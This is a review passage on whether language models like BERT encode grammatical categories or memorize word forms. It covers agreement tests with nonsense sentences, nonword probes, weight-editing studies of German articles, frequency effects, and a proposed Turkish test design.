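Another way to remove memorized forms is to keep the language and change the vocabulary. *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018) used grammatical nonsense made of real words, like Chomsky's "colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Earlier research on how people process grammar had used made-up words.

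In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) used such sentences to test whether BERT has a rule for English agreement or has only memorized which subjects go with which verbs. They trained BERT from scratch on Wikipedia so that they could count how often any subject and verb had occurred in the same sentence. They built the nonsense sentences from 200 nouns, 336 verbs and 56 sentence frames, which gave 7.5 million items such as "The sheepdog of basic needs providers ___ a damaging effect", where the correct choice is *reviews* rather than *review*. The table gives error rates in percent for BERT and for a lookup table that stores only how often each subject occurred with each verb form.

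| Sentences | Subject and verb | BERT | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Seen together in training | 3.3 | 22.9 |
| Natural | Never seen together | 8.8 | 50.0 |
| Nonsense | Seen together in training | 15.6 | 41.2 |
| Nonsense | Never seen together | 17.6 | 50.0 |

The lookup table does no better than chance on new pairs, while BERT is right on more than four out of five. This is good evidence that BERT represents number in some way that isn't tied to particular pairs. Natural sentences often contain other clues, such as a second plural verb, so the nonsense sentences are the fairer test. Most of the additional errors on nonsense sentences come from the nonsense itself, since new pairs raise the error rate by only two points.

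Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Does BERT really agree?*, found a much sharper limit when they replaced every content word, not just the subject and verb. In simple sentences like "The window fails", BERT's accuracy hardly dropped. But in sentences like "The gift in the origins reflects", where a noun of the opposite number comes between subject and verb, it fell close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. BERT had done well on meaningful sentences with the same structure, and often even better on sentences from Wikipedia, which it had seen in training.

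Lasri and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT's grammar partly depends on memorized word sequences. In a follow-up experiment, they replaced one word at a time. Replacing the subject noun had little effect, while replacing words close to the verb hurt performance the most. If BERT had failed to recognize the subject's number, replacing the subject should have had a larger effect. The failure therefore seems to lie in finding which noun the verb belongs to, which is a matter of sentence structure, and is only weak evidence against BERT having a category of number. They also didn't test people on the same sentences, some of which are hard to read.

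A test needs invented words to rule out the possibility that BERT has memorized whether individual words are singular or plural. Nonsense sentences made of real words can't rule this out, because a word like *sheepdog* appeared many times in BERT's training data and the model may have stored the fact that it is singular.

*Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) describes a test set named after Lewis Carroll's *Jabberwocky*. The researchers took one-syllable nonwords from a database, inflected them by the regular rules of English, and substituted them for words with the same detailed part of speech in the test sentences of an English UD treebank. They built the set for probes of sentence structure, but it would also suit a morphological probe.

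Such a set prevents a probe from relying on stored facts about words, but not on familiar endings. A probe that had learned *-ed* would label *gorped* as past from the ending alone. The *-s* in *gorps* makes a better test because it can mark either a plural noun or a singular verb. The set has 1,361 word forms but 2,377 combinations of form and part of speech, so many forms have more than one possible analysis, and only the sentence shows which is right.

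### The German article

The strongest recent claim for memorization concerns the German definite article, which has six singular forms for twelve combinations of gender and case:

| | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |

A model could choose a German article by working out gender and case, or by remembering which article goes with which words and contexts. In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold tried to distinguish these two possibilities by changing a model's weights. They masked articles in sentences from German Wikipedia and computed two gradients, one for the right article and one for a chosen wrong one. A gradient shows how each weight would have to change to make an answer more likely, so the difference between the two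 gradients indicates which weights matter for replacing one article with the other.

They then trained a small network to compress the gradients for one swap, such as *der* and *die* in the nominative, into a single number *h*, and to expand that number into a change for every weight. An *h* of 1 stands for the swap in one direction and −1 for the reverse. The modified model has the weights

$$\widetilde{W} = W + \alpha \,\mathrm{dec}(h)$$

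where dec(*h*) is the expanded change and *α* sets its size. If the model follows a rule, the change should affect only the combination it was trained on, or spread along grammatical lines, for instance by treating feminine nouns as masculine in every case. If the model remembers surface forms, the swap should spill over to unrelated uses of the same article.

The six models tested have 109 million to 3.2 billion parameters: three German masked language models, the multilingual EuroBERT, a German GPT-2 and a Llama model. The table shows how many percentage points three changes from *der* to *die* added to the probability of *die* in GermanBERT.

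| Change trained on | Masculine nominative | Feminine dative | Feminine genitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine nominative | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Feminine accusative and dative | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Feminine accusative and genitive | 0.66 | 1.40 | 1.85 |

Each change has its largest effect in the contexts it was trained on, but some effects extend to other contexts. The last one, trained only on feminine nouns, also makes *die* more likely before masculine subjects. A change in the opposite direction, from feminine *die* to masculine *der* in the nominative, should have made *der* less likely in the feminine dative, where a masculine noun would take *dem*. Instead, *der* became more likely there in every model except Llama. The effects are tiny because Drechsel and colleagues kept the changes small enough to preserve at least 99 percent of the model's general language ability.

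They also compared the 1,000 weights that each change affects most. For changes involving the same two articles, the greatest overlap between any two sets averaged 75 to 90 percent across the six models, depending on the articles. For a control group of changes with no articles in common, it was 39 percent. Two random sets of 1,000 weights would share almost none, so even the control changes affect many of the same weights.

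Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorized associations. The evidence shows that the models share weights across different grammatical uses of *der*, but a model that followed the rule perfectly might share many of them too. After identifying "feminine dative" or "masculine nominative", it would still have to produce *der*, and it could use the same weights to do so for both. Changing those weights would affect *der* everywhere.

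The training procedure doesn't remove this problem. It includes sentences from the other ten combinations as examples where nothing should change, but these mainly teach the small network to output an *h* of zero for them. In the final test, the researchers add the full change to the weights for every sentence. Training doesn't penalize a change for its side effects on other combinations, so spillover is weak evidence against a rule, although it counts against a separate mechanism for each combination.

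### Errors on rare forms

Li and Subramani report that their probes' errors concentrate on rare words and categories. For inflection, the probes did worst on comparatives, superlatives and uncommon verb forms, and Turkish was the language most sensitive to frequency. A probe that had found a general category should do about as well on its rare members as on its common ones.

But rarity affects the probe as well as the model, and in Finnish the effect is strong. Shapiro and colleagues probed the sixth layer of mBERT and found F1 scores of 0.90 for the genitive and 0.87 for the inessive, but 0.34 for the ablative ("from"), 0.12 for the abessive ("without") and 0 for the comitative ("together with"). The endings of the rare cases are no harder to recognize than the inessive *ssa*, but the probe had only 800 training sentences, and few of them can have contained a comitative. Because the probe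 predicts each label separately, it can also keep its training error low on a rare label by always predicting "no".

The probe's best score for the ablative was 0.51, in the embedding layer, before mBERT had mixed in any context. Its score for the genitive rose from 0.79 in that layer to 0.90 in the sixth. The probe seems to have relied on the word's ending to identify the ablative, the rarer case, which became harder to do as the vectors took in more of the sentence.

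If a probe memorizes word forms, it should do better on words it saw in training than on new ones. This was true in Spanish and Afrikaans, but some of the Hebrew and Turkish probes did better on unseen words. That is evidence against memorization, but differences between the two groups of words could also explain it. Familiar words include many pronouns and other function words with irregular forms, while new ones are more often nouns and verbs with regular endings.

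Wei and colleagues varied how often verb forms occurred in BERT's training text and showed that frequency directly affects agreement errors. They also trained probes to label verb forms as singular or plural. BERT's errors on rare verbs could be explained by its not having learned whether the form is singular or plural, rather than by a failure to apply the agreement rule. So at least for number in English verbs, rare forms are a weakness of the model and not just of the probe.

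BERT makes a different kind of error when the wrong form of a verb is much more common than the right one. For example, *combat*, which is also a noun, occurs 102 times as often as *combats* in the training text. In the nonsense sentences, BERT's error rate was 2.2 percent when the right form was at least 16 times as common as the wrong one. When the wrong form was at least 16 times as common, the error rate was 62.5 percent, which is worse than guessing. BERT tended to produce the common form even when the rule required the other, and the probes did not explain these errors.

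### Whether the findings conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from assuming that a model can't use both rules and memory. Wei and colleagues propose that the model has categories and a rule but sometimes puts a word in the wrong category. That would explain why BERT handles new pairs of familiar words well and rare verbs badly. It would also fit noun gender, where having the category doesn't help unless the model has learned each noun's gender. Explaining the errors caused by common competitors requires a further assumption, that a strong learned preference can override the rule.

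The German results fit this mixture too, because a model can use shared weights to produce *der* and still represent gender and case correctly. They would also fit a model that had only remembered contexts. The evidence for a category is strongest for number in English, where the erasure experiments also support one. High probing accuracy doesn't show whether mBERT uses categories or remembered forms for case and gender, and neither does the German study, which didn't include mBERT.

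### A test that would separate the explanations

A better dataset would independently vary whether the stem is familiar, whether the ending is common, and whether the form has more than one reading. Turkish is well suited to this. For example, the stem could be a familiar noun such as *ev* ("house") or an invented one such as *pev*.

| Type of form | Real noun | Invented noun | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
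| Common ending, one reading | *evde* | *pevde* | Locative ("in the house") |
| Rare ending, one reading | *evce* | *pevce* | Equative ("as a household") |
| Two common readings | *evi* | *pevi* | Accusative ("the house") or nominative ("his or her house") |
| Two readings, one rare | *evin* | *pevin* | Genitive ("of the house") or nominative ("your house") |

If correct answers depend on stored facts about words, accuracy should drop sharply for all the invented nouns. If they depend on familiar endings, *pevde* should be as easy as *evde*, but the probe should do badly on rare endings and always choose the more common reading of *evin*. If the vectors contain a category, accuracy should stay high in every row. Current probes do worst on the rare endings. Shapiro and colleagues found F1 scores of 0.36 for the Turkish equative and 0.04 for the label for "your" on a noun.

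Treebanks can't fill these rows, so a researcher would have to write sentence frames and insert the nouns, as Wei and colleagues did. The researcher should also train the probe on equal numbers of examples with rare and common endings. Any remaining difference would then come from the model or its subwords, not from unequal training data.

Turkish allows an even stricter version, because the two readings of *evin* have different endings on nouns that end in a vowel. *Araba* ("car") becomes *arabanın* ("of the car") or *araban* ("your car"). The researcher could train the probe only on nouns like *araba* and test it on nouns like *ev*. The correct label is genitive in *evin kapısı* ("the door of the house") and nominative in *evin güzel* ("your house is beautiful"). A probe that had learned endings would give both the same label and score 50 percent on a balanced test. To label both correctly,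 it would need vectors that group genitives together even when their form doesn't distinguish them. As in the test proposed for German articles, the neighboring words would also have to differ between training and test.

To test gender with an invented noun, researchers must first give the noun a gender. *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning* (2024) describes a way to do this in French. The researchers teach a language model a new noun from a few examples, then test whether other words agree with it in four kinds of agreement. If the model has seen the noun only with an article but still chooses the right adjective form, it can't have remembered that combination. Researchers could then use a probe trained on ordinary nouns to look for gender in the new noun's vector, and erase what the probe finds to see whether the model's choice of adjective depends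 on it.
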